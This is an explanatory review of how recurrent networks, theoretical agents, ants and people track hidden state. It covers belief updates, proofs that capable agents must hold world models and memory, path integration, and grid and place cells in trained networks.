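In some environments, it would need only simple arithmetic. In the ring with reliable movement, each cell can gain a point whenever a reading matches it. After the first door, cells 1 to 5 have 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0 points. Moving forward shifts the scores to 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1, and the second door brings them to 1, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Each point makes a cell nine times as likely (0.9 against 0.1), so cell 2 is nine times as likely as any other cell, which again gives it a probability of 69 per cent.

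The points are logarithms of the belief, up to a constant. A linear recurrent network multiplies its old activity by a matrix and adds a function of the new input. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) proved in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* that such a network can reproduce the logarithm of the belief exactly when actions move the agent without randomness and never merge two states into one. When moves occasionally fail, a version that gradually discounts old points still identifies the true state almost always, and its error rate shrinks about as fast as the exact filter's as failures become rarer.

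The test used a ring of twelve positions with four beacons, where the agent overshot 5 per cent of the time and slipped another 5 per cent. Agents that received the exact belief earned the most reward. Agents with the hand-built linear filter came close, while those that had to learn a linear memory from scratch earned less, even with 256 units instead of 12. Agents that received the exact filter's raw logarithms instead of probabilities learned slowly and erratically, because those numbers drift further and further below zero.

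Training can lead a network to track a belief. Kanitscheider and Fiete (2016), in *Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses*, trained a network of 256 recurrent units to report the position of a simulated rat in a ten-sided arena. The network received noisy speed and direction signals and, when the rat touched a wall, its distance and angle to that wall, which could be the same in many places. The network's error matched that of a particle filter, which approximates a belief with a set of sampled positions, here 1,000 of them, even though the filter was given the arena's exact shape. An estimator that corrected a single best guess did much worse. The network's activity also predicted how spread out the filter's belief was, so the network was tracking uncertainty as well as position. In arenas it had not been trained in, its error was about 50 per cent higher than that of a filter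 given the shape.

Voigts, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial reasoning via recurrent neural dynamics in mouse retrosplenial cortex*, looked for something similar in animals. Mice in a round arena had to find the correct one of two identical landmarks, and could see at most one at a time. After seeing the first landmark, a mouse could be in either of two places, and only the distance and direction to the second landmark settled which. A recurrent network trained on a simplified version of the task held both possibilities in its activity until it saw the second landmark, then dropped one. It was as accurate as a nearly optimal particle filter. When the researchers told the network which landmark it was seeing, it never held both possibilities at once.

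The mice learned the task too. The researchers recorded from their retrosplenial cortex, which combines self-motion with visual information. Just before the second landmark appeared, its activity differed according to which landmark it would turn out to be, even on trials where the mice had moved and seen the same things around that moment. The activity also predicted whether the mouse would choose correctly. This is good evidence that the cortex carries competing hypotheses forward in time, but not that it assigns them accurate probabilities.

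The network in the arena was trained on its true position, which favours a belief-like code. Lambrechts and colleagues used only reward to train networks to estimate the value of each action in a T-shaped maze with a cue at the start and a corridor of 50 cells. The researchers then measured how much information the hidden activity shared with the exact belief. The maximum possible was 6.67 bits, and the best networks reached about 6.5. No network with less than 5 bits achieved the highest return.

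Since movement in this maze was reliable, the exact belief was always certain, so the result mainly shows that the networks tracked the agent's position. But the pattern was similar when 30 per cent of moves went in a random direction, and in a task where the agent climbed a mountain guided only by a noisy altimeter. The link between information and return is only a correlation (0.82 in the 50-cell maze, 0.53 in one of 100 cells), and a poor memory could lower both.

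Transformers can develop similar codes when they learn to predict sequences. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that a linear projection of a trained transformer's activity reproduced the fractal pattern formed by the exact beliefs. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* that these networks carry out only a partial form of Bayesian updating, limited by what their architecture can compute in parallel.

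### Enough, but not required

An agent with the exact belief and the best policy for it does as well as one that remembers everything, but an agent does not always need a belief to perform well. One bit of memory was enough in the corridor of three identical cells, and it is enough to turn correctly in the T-shaped maze. The networks of Lambrechts and colleagues probably held more than one bit because they estimated values, and with discounting the value of a move depends on the distance to the treasure.

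They also added variables to the environment that changed at random and had no effect on reward. The information the networks held about these variables fell during training, although an exact belief would have kept tracking them.

Hennig and colleagues tested the point more directly, with networks that learned to predict rewards following an odour. The task had 25 hidden states. With 50 units, a linear readout of a trained network's activity explained 61 to 67 per cent of the variation in the exact beliefs, compared with about 40 per cent for an untrained one. Networks with only two units predicted reward just as accurately, but their activity resembled the beliefs much less, so the task did not require a belief-like code.

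Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, argue that a network used for control needs only the part of a belief that the best action depends on. In their setting, this is how the expected future cost changes with the state. Networks trained on reward alone mostly encoded this only to the extent that it followed from tracking the state, but adding it as a training target improved the walking of two simulated humanoid robots.

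*Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) compares ways of compressing a particle filter's belief for a learning agent across eight tasks. The compression that best reconstructs the belief is not always the best input for choosing actions. But training the compression on a narrow target can hurt if it removes the uncertainty an agent needs to recognize when to gather information. Establishing how much any capable agent must keep requires a proof that no smaller summary would be enough.

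## Proofs that capable agents must keep an internal state

A proof that good behaviour requires an agent to hold some information must show that no agent can do equally well without it. Cyberneticians attempted a proof of this kind more than fifty years ago.

### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) studies regulators, meaning devices or animals that keep an outcome steady while their surroundings vary. The system's state S and the regulator's response R together determine an outcome Z. A regulator is better the lower the entropy of Z, which means the outcome varies less. An ideal thermostat would produce the same temperature in any weather.

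Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state in the same way. Suppose that, in one state, a regulator's responses sometimes lead to outcome 1 and sometimes to outcome 2. Shifting some probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so this regulator is not among the best. All of a best regulator's responses to a given state must therefore lead to one outcome, and the simplest such regulator uses only one of those responses. Its response is then a function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system. They concluded that model-making had changed "from optional to compulsory", for brains as well as for machines.

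The good regulator theorem defines a model too loosely. A bolt keeps a door shut whatever the wind does. Because a response that never changes still counts as a function of the wind, the definition makes the bolt a model of the wind. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) rejects the theorem as evidence for this reason. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that a real model has to make predictions that represent parts of the system and that the agent can use. The essay *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* adds that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state perfectly, so the regulator doesn't have to infer it.

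The essay then repairs the theorem by giving the regulator information in two rounds. The regulator has to store a summary of the first round before the second round determines its task. Suppose a robot explores an office in the morning and receives its errand in the afternoon. If two different mornings would leave it with different beliefs about the building, and some possible errand calls for different actions under those beliefs, then its memory has to differ after the two mornings. When such an errand exists for every pair of different beliefs, the smallest memory that still allows perfect decisions is equivalent to the belief state.

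This version assumes that the agent decides perfectly and stores as little as possible, which real agents don't do. But it shows how to exclude the bolt, since one fixed response can be ideal for one task but not for a wide enough range of tasks.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues use a range of goals to recover the transition probabilities. Their environment is an MDP without rewards, in which the agent sees the true state and can get from any state to any other. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth *n* is the number of steps in its longest sequence. On every goal up to some depth, the agent has to succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. For example, if δ = 0.1 and the best agent achieves a goal 80 per cent of the time,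 the agent must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time.

Suppose someone wants to know how likely action *a* in state *s* is to lead to state *s′*. They give the agent an either-or goal, which requires it to go to *s* and take action *a* a total of *n* times. The agent can satisfy the goal in two ways:

- It starts with one agreed action, and *a* then leads to *s′* at most *r* times.
- It starts with a different agreed action, and *a* then leads to *s′* more than *r* times.

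The agent can't affect how often *a* works, so it can only use its first action to pick the likelier alternative. Suppose a robot's forward moves on a polished floor succeed 80 per cent of the time. In ten tries, the chance of at most seven successes is 32 per cent, and the chance of at most eight is 62 per cent. The best agent therefore chooses "more than *r*" when *r* is 7 and "at most *r*" when *r* is 8. From that switch alone, an observer could work out that the move succeeds between about 74 and 84 per cent of the time, and more tries would narrow the range.

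An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. Richens and colleagues proved that the estimate P̂ still satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability. For the polished floor and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.06 at depth 100 and 0.019 at depth 1,000. The bound shrinks towards zero with depth for any δ below 1, so even an agent that often fails at long goals must have accurate information about the transitions. It can be badly wrong, in relative terms, about very rare ones.

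The long sequences are essential because an agent trying to reach a state on the next step needs to know only which action is most likely to lead there, not how likely that action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is optimal only for such one-step goals, its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the bound useless. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and their error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

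The theorem establishes that the agent's policy contains a model, but not that the agent plans with it or needs internal state. An agent that can see where it is needs no internal state if the floor is equally slippery in every episode, because its weights can store the 80 per cent figure. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that the past becomes useful when the environment is unknown, even to an agent that sees the full state, because earlier moves show how this environment behaves. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) similarly argues that an agent which sees only its own trajectory, with no label for its task, must hold its knowledge of the world in memory.

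### Agents that cannot see the state

Richens and colleagues left partial observability as an open problem. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends their result in two steps. The first allows the agent to choose at random.

If agents can choose at random, the limit on failure must be stricter, with δ below one half. An agent that picks between the two alternatives of an either-or goal by coin toss always does at least half as well as the best agent, so with δ = 0.5 it would count as competent even though its choices would give no information. The error bound is also looser. For the polished floor with δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 201, it is 0.066, compared with 0.042 for deterministic agents.

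Under partial observability, Cifuentes proves the same bound as for random policies. The assumptions about who sees what are as follows:

- The agent receives only observations, plus its own past actions. The observations can be as poor as one likes, even identical in every state.
- The goals refer to the true states, and the true states determine whether the agent has succeeded. An agent can therefore achieve a goal without knowing it.

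Even an agent that sees nothing useful must know how its environment works. Cifuentes explains that because these goals have no time limit, the best agent can choose an alternative with its first action and then move at random. Eventually it will have taken action *a* in state *s* as often as the goal requires. The agent needs to know the probability P to make its first choice well, but it never needs to know where it is.

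The extension therefore doesn't show that a navigating agent has to track anything. The random walker only has to remember that its first move is over. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking a long time might make the theorem false. An agent could also be optimal without knowing the environment if the goals referred to observations instead of states. For example, if everything looks the same, the agent has nothing to learn about what it will see.

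### Bets about what comes next

Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a result about memory. The proof takes tests, the sequences of actions and observations on which predictive state representations are built, and turns each one into a bet. The agent bets yes or no on whether a given series of actions will produce a given observation, for example whether turning left and walking to the end of the corridor will bring the printer into view. The environment then carries out the actions, unaffected by the bet, and the agent wins if it was right.

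Suppose the right bet wins with probability ½ + m and the wrong one with probability ½ − m, where *m* is the margin. If the agent makes the wrong bet with probability *w*, its chance of winning is 2mw below the best possible. Nayebi defines regret as this loss divided by the best possible chance of winning:

regret = w · 2m / (½ + m) = w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

With a margin of 0.25, the right bet wins 75 per cent of the time and the wrong one 25 per cent. An agent that always makes the wrong bet wins a third as often as it could, so its regret is ⅔. When the outcome is a coin flip, the margin is zero and neither bet causes any regret.

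The factor c(g) = 4g/(1 + 2g) grows with the margin, so each wrong bet at a margin of at least *g* has a regret of at least c(g). Low regret therefore limits the number of wrong bets. Suppose an agent's regret averages 0.05 over all its bets, and half of them have a margin of 0.25 or more. It can bet wrongly on at most 15 per cent of that half. The agent may choose at random and may fail badly at some goals, since only its average regret matters. Richens and colleagues, by contrast, assume that the agent is competent at every goal.

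If nearly every test comes out yes, an agent that always bets yes has almost no regret, even if it knows nothing. Nayebi therefore requires the tests to include a fair share of both confident yeses and confident noes.

Even perfect bets reveal little about what the agent believes, because it bets the same way whether it thinks it has a 60 or a 90 per cent chance of seeing the printer. Nayebi recovers this probability by having the agent choose between betting on the test and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. The chance of winning at which the agent starts to prefer the ticket estimates how likely it thinks the observation is. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error of this estimate is at most 0.05.

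### The memory theorem

The memory theorem describes what happens when an agent's memory does not distinguish two histories. Nayebi calls this memory M and requires the agent's bets to depend on its history only through M, so M contains all the information the agent uses to bet, including what it takes from its current view. The memory merges two histories if M is the same after both.

Now draw at random a test and a pair of histories that end in the same observation. Let *q* be the share of draws that meet both of these conditions:

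- The memory merges the two histories.
- The two histories call for opposite bets on the test, each with a margin of at least *g*.

Then, averaged over all draws and over both histories in each pair,

regret ≥ q · c(g) / 2

If the memory merges two histories, the agent bets yes with the same probability *x* after both. It is wrong with probability 1 − *x* where yes is the right bet and with probability *x* where no is right, which averages to one half for any *x*. Each wrong bet adds at least c(g) to the regret, so each draw of this kind adds at least c(g)/2 on average. The other draws can't lower the total because regret is never negative.

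With q = 0.3 and g = 0.25, c(g) is ⅔, and the regret is at least 0.3 × ⅔ ÷ 2 = 0.10.

Suppose a robot comes out of the lift at a junction that looks identical on the fourth and seventh floors. If it turns left and walks to the end of the corridor, it has a 75 per cent chance of seeing the printer on the fourth floor and a 25 per cent chance on the seventh. If it has forgotten which button it pressed, it has to use the same rule on both floors.

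| How the robot bets on seeing the printer | Wins, fourth floor | Wins, seventh floor | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 75% | 25% | 0.33 |
| Yes nine times in ten | 70% | 30% | 0.33 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 0.33 |
| Yes on the fourth floor, no on the seventh | 75% | 75% | 0 |

The last rule requires the robot to remember the floor, which takes one bit of internal state. The other rules all give the same regret. If this question about these two junctions makes up 30 per cent of the draws, and the robot uses one of those other rules for it but bets perfectly on the rest, its average regret is exactly 0.10.

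In the corridor of three identical cells, an agent without memory gained a lot by choosing at random, because it could keep trying until it reached the goal. Random choice doesn't help with a single bet, because the agent can't try again.

The allocentric task of Pedamonti and colleagues is close to the extreme case, because trials that looked the same at the junction required opposite turns with certainty. As *g* approaches ½, c(g) approaches 1, and if the memory merges every pair, the bound approaches one half. The feedforward network scored 50 per cent on that task, which is a regret of one half.

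A memoryless policy responds the same way to all histories that end in the same observation. If some of those histories call for confident opposite bets, and the tests include those bets, an agent needs internal state to achieve low regret.

The inequality also implies that *q* is at most 2 × regret ÷ c(g). At a margin of 0.25, an agent with an average regret of 0.02 merges histories that call for opposite bets in at most 6 per cent of draws. An observer can therefore learn something about an agent's memory from its scores, without examining the network.

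### Limits of the memory theorem

The theorem requires an agent to keep the distinctions that the tests depend on, but no others. If no test depends on the floor, the robot can forget the floor and do just as well. It can also merge a history that gives a 75 per cent chance of seeing the printer with one that gives a 95 per cent chance, because yes is the best answer in both cases. The theorem therefore requires less than a belief state, which would keep the two apart. Nayebi also shows that if two agents have vanishing regret on the same tests and neither keeps unnecessary distinctions, they sort histories into the same groups, although they may label the groups differently. The tests determine the grouping, so two places that are far apart can end up in the same group.

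Betting also differs from navigation because the environment carries out a fixed series of actions after each bet, so the agent cannot stop to collect more information. A real robot that has forgotten which floor it is on might find a sign a few metres away. Forgetting would then lead to a short detour, and the loss could be much smaller than the bound for a single bet. The memory theorem is therefore most relevant to navigation when an agent can't easily recover what it has forgotten, as in the maze where the markers lie behind it.

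The theorem also leaves the form of the memory open. M could be one number, a list of past moves, a floor plan or a complete recording of everything the agent has seen, as long as it separates the right histories. So only experiments can show whether trained networks contain maps.

Agents are also rarely competent everywhere. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider deterministic policies that depend only on the current state and the goal. They prove that if such a policy is not optimal, then for any δ below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, on which its failure rate exceeds δ, because small weaknesses add up over long goals. If a robot gets through a door 90 per cent as often as the best robot could, its relative success on a goal that requires 22 passages is below 10 per cent. An imperfect agent of this kind can therefore satisfy the assumption of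 Richens and colleagues, that one failure rate covers every goal, only up to a limited depth.

Lu and colleagues respond by checking one transition at a time. They use goals whose best possible success rate depends on a single transition probability, and ask whether the agent is competent at those. If it is, its choices determine that probability with an error of at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

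On the polished floor at depth 100, with δ = 0.1, this comes to 0.026, less than half the 0.06 from the formula for universally competent agents. But the check requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it, so it can be used to audit an agent in a known environment, not to discover how the environment works.

The researchers tested this check in a maze with 625 states. When they put a key and a door at transitions that passed the check, the agent reliably fetched the key and unlocked the door. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that failed the check, the agent often got stuck in loops. They had built the agent to plan with a model estimated from limited experience, so the experiment does not show that agents without a built-in model would have to acquire one.

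An agent's behaviour is weak evidence about what it knows when it pursues goals at which it is not competent. Lu and colleagues prove that one can always construct a false model under which the agent's poor choices would be good. A robot that keeps taking the wrong corridor may remember the layout incorrectly, or it may remember it correctly and plan badly, and we can't tell which from its route alone.

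## Tracking position and heading from self-motion

A robot needs to store only once which lift button it pressed, but its pose (position and heading) changes with every move. If its sensors don't reveal its pose, it has to keep updating an estimate by path integration. Cheung and Vickerstaff (2010), in *Finding the Way with a Noisy Brain*, trace the idea of path integration to Charles Darwin, who realized in 1873 that people in northern Siberia probably found their way by keeping mental track of their turns and distances.

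### Adding up movements

Suppose that at each step the agent turns by an angle δ and then moves forward by a distance L. It updates its heading θ first and its position (x, y) second:

θ_new = θ_old + δ

x_new = x_old + L cos θ_new

y_new = y_old + L sin θ_new

Here x and y are the distances east and north in metres, and θ is the heading, measured anticlockwise from east. A robot that starts at the main entrance facing east, rolls 10 m, turns left by 90° and rolls another 4 m ends at (10, 4). The entrance is now 10.8 m away, and the robot must turn 112° to its left to face it. If no wall is in the way, it can return in a straight line, along a path it has never travelled.

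The method needs only three numbers of internal state, however long the journey. It doesn't need a list of past moves.

### Why errors in heading do more harm

If a wheel slips and the robot travels 5 cm less than it measures, its position estimate is wrong by 5 cm from then on. An error in measuring a turn is worse because it affects every later step. An unnoticed error of 1° puts the robot 17 cm off after 10 m of straight travel and 1.7 m off after 100 m.

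Real agents constantly make small errors. If a robot tries to go straight for 200 steps and the length of each step varies randomly by 10 per cent, some of the errors cancel, and the error in distance travelled is typically about 1.4 step lengths. If instead the robot's heading changes by a random 1° or so at each step, it typically ends up about 28 step lengths to one side. While the heading error is still small, quadrupling the number of steps doubles the distance error and multiplies the sideways error by eight.

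### The value of a compass

An agent can keep heading errors from adding up if it has a compass, meaning any outside reference for direction, such as the sun, the Earth's magnetic field or a distant tower. Cheung, Zhang and colleagues (2007), in *Animal navigation*, showed that an agent with a compass can travel any distance from its start, while an agent that relies only on its sense of its own turns makes limited progress on average, however many steps it takes.

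To see why, suppose an agent tries to walk along a straight line in steps of length 1. At each step it makes a random turning error, which follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *s*, in radians. A step taken at an angle φ to the line makes progress of cos φ. The average of the cosine over such errors is

b = exp(−s²/2)

With a compass, the agent corrects its direction before each step, so each step suffers only from its own error. Average progress after *n* steps is

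n × b

Without a compass, the agent's direction at step *k* contains all *k* errors so far. Their sum has variance ks², so the average progress of that step is exp(−ks²/2), which equals b^k. Adding up all the steps gives

b + b² + … + bⁿ = b(1 − bⁿ)/(1 − b)

As *n* grows, bⁿ shrinks toward zero, and the total approaches b/(1 − b). With an error of 10° per step, *b* is 0.985 and the limit is about 65 step lengths.

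| Steps taken | Average progress with a compass | Average progress without |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8 | 9.2 |
| 50 | 49.2 | 34.7 |
| 200 | 197.0 | 62.1 |
| 1,000 | 984.9 | 65.2 |

The limit is about 2/s², so halving the error to 5° raises the limit about fourfold, to 262 step lengths. Better turning sensors therefore delay the problem but do not remove it.

The limit applies to the average position of many agents. A single agent can get further than that, but in a direction it cannot predict. After 200 steps with an error of 10°, an agent with a compass is typically 2.4 step lengths from its average end point, and an agent without one is typically 119 step lengths away. An agent that chose a completely random direction at every step would typically be 14 away. The agent without a compass is harder to locate than the random one because it moves fairly straight for a while in a wrong direction.

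Cheung and Vickerstaff apply the same reasoning to an animal's record of its own position, which neural noise can corrupt. Suppose an ant stores its nest's position egocentrically, as "ten metres behind me". It must rotate this record whenever it turns, and if each rotation adds a small random error, the stored direction drifts as a walker's path does without a compass. If the ant instead stores metres east and metres north, turning on the spot doesn't change the record. Cheung and Vickerstaff compared four classes of spatial representation and proved that only one tolerates this noise. They don't extend this conclusion to robots, since a computer can store coordinates to 16 digits and add them without random errors.

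### People and ants

For *Walking straight into circles* (2009), Jan Souman, Marc Ernst and colleagues used GPS to track volunteers trying to walk straight for several hours through a German forest or the Sahara. Yong (2009), in *Do lost people really go round in circles?*, reports that two people who walked in the forest on a sunny day kept to a straight line, except during the first fifteen minutes, when a cloud hid the sun. Four others walked on cloudier days, and all went in circles and crossed their own paths without knowing it. In the desert, a man walking at night kept his course until clouds covered the moon, then made several sharp turns and headed back the way he had come.

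That experiment had few walkers, and the researchers could not control the weather. In another experiment, they blindfolded 15 people in a large field and asked them to walk straight ahead for 50 minutes. Within a few minutes, the walkers' average distance from the start levelled off at around 100 m. Some walked in circles less than 20 m across.

Only three of the 15 blindfolded walkers consistently veered to one side, and differences in leg strength did not predict the direction, which counts against the popular explanation that one leg is longer or stronger than the other. In the Max Planck Society's *Walking in circles* (2009), Souman attributes the circling to small random errors in the senses, which add up until a person's idea of straight ahead is wrong. Lifting the blindfold for one minute in every five or ten was enough for people to set off straight again.

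With steps of 0.7 m, a limit of 100 m in the formula corresponds to an error of about 7° per step. But the formula treats each error as independent of the last, so it doesn't explain the small circles. Those require a run of errors to the same side, which could happen if the walker's sense of straight ahead has drifted.

The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* forages across Tunisian salt pans on trips that can cover more than 1 km and last over an hour (Bollig, Freire and colleagues, 2026, *Aggressive conflict used as landmark information in homing desert ants*). It uses the sky as a compass and its steps to measure distance, and when it finds food it heads straight for its nest.

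If an experimenter carries a desert ant from the food to the nest entrance, the ant runs off in the direction that would have led home from the food instead of going in, despite the smell of the nest and the presence of its nestmates. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) cites this earlier finding as evidence of how heavily the ants depend on path integration. An ant resets its position estimate to zero only inside the nest.

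Voegeli and colleagues also tested whether ants could travel between two feeders by a route they had never used. Ants learned to reach feeder A through one channel and feeder B through another, with walls that hid everything but a strip of sky. The researchers then removed the food and opened a new channel that ran from A both towards B and in the opposite direction. Of 60 ants, 40 first searched on B's side before turning back. Of the ants that knew only feeder A, eight went left and nine went right. An ant could find this shortcut without a map, by subtracting one remembered vector from another, although researchers have often treated new shortcuts as proof of a map.

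Even with a compass, an ant makes errors that grow with distance. If the nest isn't where the ant expects it, the ant walks in widening loops around that spot, and it searches a larger area after a longer trip. An agent that has to cover long distances also needs a way to correct its estimate of its position.

### Landmarks and loop closure

A landmark at a known position provides such a correction. Suppose path integration puts a robot 50 m along a corridor, with a standard deviation of 2 m, and the sight of a familiar door puts it at 47 m, with a standard deviation of 1 m. The best combined estimate weights each figure by the inverse of its variance:

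(50 × ¼ + 47 × 1) / (¼ + 1) = 47.6 m

The combined standard deviation is 0.9 m, smaller than either original. This is the belief update again, with movement supplying the prediction and the door the observation. If the robot sees another familiar door every 20 m, its error depends on the distance since the last door instead of the length of the whole journey.

Landmarks can also overrule path integration. On bare salt pans, *Cataglyphis fortis* builds hills over its nests. Jiang and Knaden (2026), in *How the desert ant Cataglyphis fortis uses its nest hill for homing*, caught ants on their way home and released them where path integration would lead them to another colony's nest. All the ants approached a hill about the size of their own, but many avoided one of a different size. Only one in 22 ants from a nest without a hill approached a foreign nest that had one.

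A robot in an unfamiliar building has no known landmarks, but it can correct its estimated path when it recognizes a place it has already visited. This is called loop closure. Suppose a robot leaves the entrance, follows four 20 m corridors and arrives back at the entrance, but path integration puts it 2 m east of there. Once it recognizes the entrance, it can remove this 2 m error. If it assumes that the error built up evenly, it can also shift its estimates of the three corners west by 0.5 m, 1 m and 1.5 m to correct its map.

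Loop closure takes more memory than path integration, because the robot has to remember what earlier places looked like as well as its current pose. Perceptual aliasing also makes it risky, since a robot that mistakes a corner on the seventh floor for the matching one on the fourth would merge the two floors in its map.

A robot needs its pose to put what it sees in the right place on the map, and it needs the map to correct its pose, so simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM) estimates both together. The hidden state then includes the positions of landmarks as well as the robot's pose, and each sighting can improve the estimates of both. Many SLAM programs store a series of past poses, with measured movements linking each pose to the next and loop closures linking poses from far apart in the journey. The program adjusts all the poses to fit these links as well as possible, giving more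 weight to the more reliable links.

Dukenbaev, Gerstenslager and colleagues argue in *A Reinforcement Learning-Based Model for Mapping and Goal-Directed Navigation* (2026) that SLAM often struggles when sensors are sparse and that it uses a lot of memory and computing power. They propose a competing method based on the brain, so they have a reason to stress these weaknesses.

### Cells that signal position and heading

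Neuroscientists have found several types of neuron in mammals whose activity depends on the animal's pose:

- Head-direction cells are active when the animal faces a particular direction in the surrounding world. Each cell prefers its own direction, so together they work like a compass dial.
- Place cells, in the hippocampus, are active when the animal is in a particular place. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky described them in 1971.
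- Grid cells, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, are active at many places that form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. Their discovery in 2005 contributed to the 2014 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine.

A single grid cell is active at many places, so it cannot identify one. But grid cells come in groups with different spacings, and several groups together can identify a place. For example, suppose three groups have patterns that repeat every 3, 4 and 5 m along a corridor. At 17 m, the remainders after dividing by these spacings are 2, 1 and 2, and no other whole number of metres below 60 gives the same three. If the animal walks 4 m further, each group adds 4 and starts again from zero whenever it reaches its own spacing, giving 0, 1 and 1, which are the remainders for 21 m. Each group can therefore carry out path integration separately, and comparing the groups' remainders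 at two places gives the distance between those places.

### Networks trained to integrate their motion

If grid cells are a good solution to path integration, a network trained on that task might develop something similar. In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained a recurrent network of 100 units to output the x and y coordinates of a simulated animal. The network received the animal's speed and direction at each of 500 time steps. The direction was relative to the arena, so the network effectively had a compass and only had to add up movements. Training penalized high activity and large input and output weights, and the units were noisy.

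Cueva and Wei's trained network tracked position accurately. Some units were active at regularly spaced places, others along walls or in parallel bands, and many in irregular patches. Units that responded to walls appeared before grid-like ones during training, which roughly matches the order in young rats. But the lattice depended on the shape of the arena and was rectangular in a square one, where real grid cells usually keep a triangular lattice. Cueva and Wei suggest that rats raised in a single square enclosure might develop square lattices too.

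Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, trained a recurrent network to reproduce the activity of simulated place and head-direction cells from speed and turning signals, so it had to track its heading as well as its position. In an arena 2.2 m wide, its average position error after 15 seconds of movement was 16 cm, compared with 91 cm before training.

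The network had a layer of 512 units between its recurrent units and its output, and 129 of them (25 per cent) had triangular, grid-like activity. Their spacings clustered around 47, 70 and 106 cm, with a ratio of about 1.5 between neighbouring clusters, similar to the ratio in rodents. Over 100 repetitions, an average of 23 per cent of units were grid-like. Grid-like units emerged only with regularization, meaning constraints on training such as switching off a random half of the layer at each step.

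Banino and colleagues then built this network into an agent that had to find a hidden goal and return to it from different starting points. The agent's speed and turning signals were noisy, but 5 per cent of the time it also received estimates of its position and heading from its camera images. After 15 seconds, its position estimate was off by 12 cm on average.

Whenever the agent reached the goal, the system saved the activity of the grid layer and passed it to a second recurrent network, which chose the agent's movements. When the researchers replaced this saved activity with a pattern from another place, the agent went straight to that place and circled around it. Silencing the most grid-like units in the saved pattern harmed the agent's performance more than silencing other units. In larger mazes, the agent reached the goal more often than a human expert and took shortcuts when doors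 opened.

This is strong evidence that a trained agent can use a grid-like code to head for a remembered place. But the designers built the system to save the code at the goal, so the experiment does not show that an agent would discover this strategy by itself.

### Are the grids a product of the task?

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) dispute the claim that training on path integration is enough to explain grid cells. They trained networks with many different settings. Nearly all learned to integrate their path, but almost none developed grid-like units. The exceptions had training targets that the researchers had chosen and fine-tuned to produce grids, and even their grid-like units lacked key properties of biological grid cells.

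The training targets include simulated place cells in which a ring of reduced activity surrounds the central peak. Ben Sorscher and colleagues had used such targets in a unified theory of how grid cells arise. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) questioned that theory's assumptions and concluded that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

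The objection weakens the case that these networks explain the brain, but not the evidence that recurrent networks can track their position. If nearly all the networks succeed and few have grids, an agent can integrate its path without a grid code. This is consistent with the memory theorem, which does not specify what form an agent's memory must take.

Later researchers responded by looking for simpler conditions that produce grids. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) reports triangular grids in several types of network after a change to how they process velocity. After the change, a movement of a given length alters the network's activity by the same amount in every direction. Schaeffer, Khona, Fiete and others also produced grid cells with several spacings by training networks to represent nearby positions similarly.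 Both results support the view that grids depend on some constraint beyond path integration.

### Grid and place fields in one network

Banino and colleagues included place cells in their network's training targets, so their work could not show where place cells come from. *REMI* (Wang, Morris and colleagues, 2025) still had to train its grid units on simulated grid-cell activity, because no existing model produced grid cells and place cells together. Place cells emerged in that network, which could also use sensory signals from a location to recover the matching grid activity. This ability could let a network correct drift in its position estimate when it recognizes a place.

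A year later, the same group removed the need for either target. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026) trained 2,048 recurrent units to predict the next sensory observation from a partly hidden version of the current one. The network also received the agent's speed and latest rotation, but never its position. As in the brain, each unit could only excite others or only inhibit them. Half the units received outside input, and the rest received signals only from other units.

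After training, 58 units, most of which received no outside input, passed the test for grid cells, and 307 passed the test for place cells. Wang and colleagues suggest that the place-like units restore missing parts of an observation, while the grid-like units use movement to predict the next one. These roles resemble the two main steps of a belief update, weighting possible states by the observation and predicting the next state from the action.

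The result answers part of the objection, since nobody gave the network place cells to copy, but it still depends on design choices. When each unit could both excite and inhibit, the number of grid cells fell from 58 to 3. When the network could learn a constant offset for each unit's activity, no unit passed the test. Across ten random starting points, the number of grid-like units averaged 30 with a standard deviation of 19, while place-like units stayed close to 299. The grids also had only one typical spacing, unlike those in animals.

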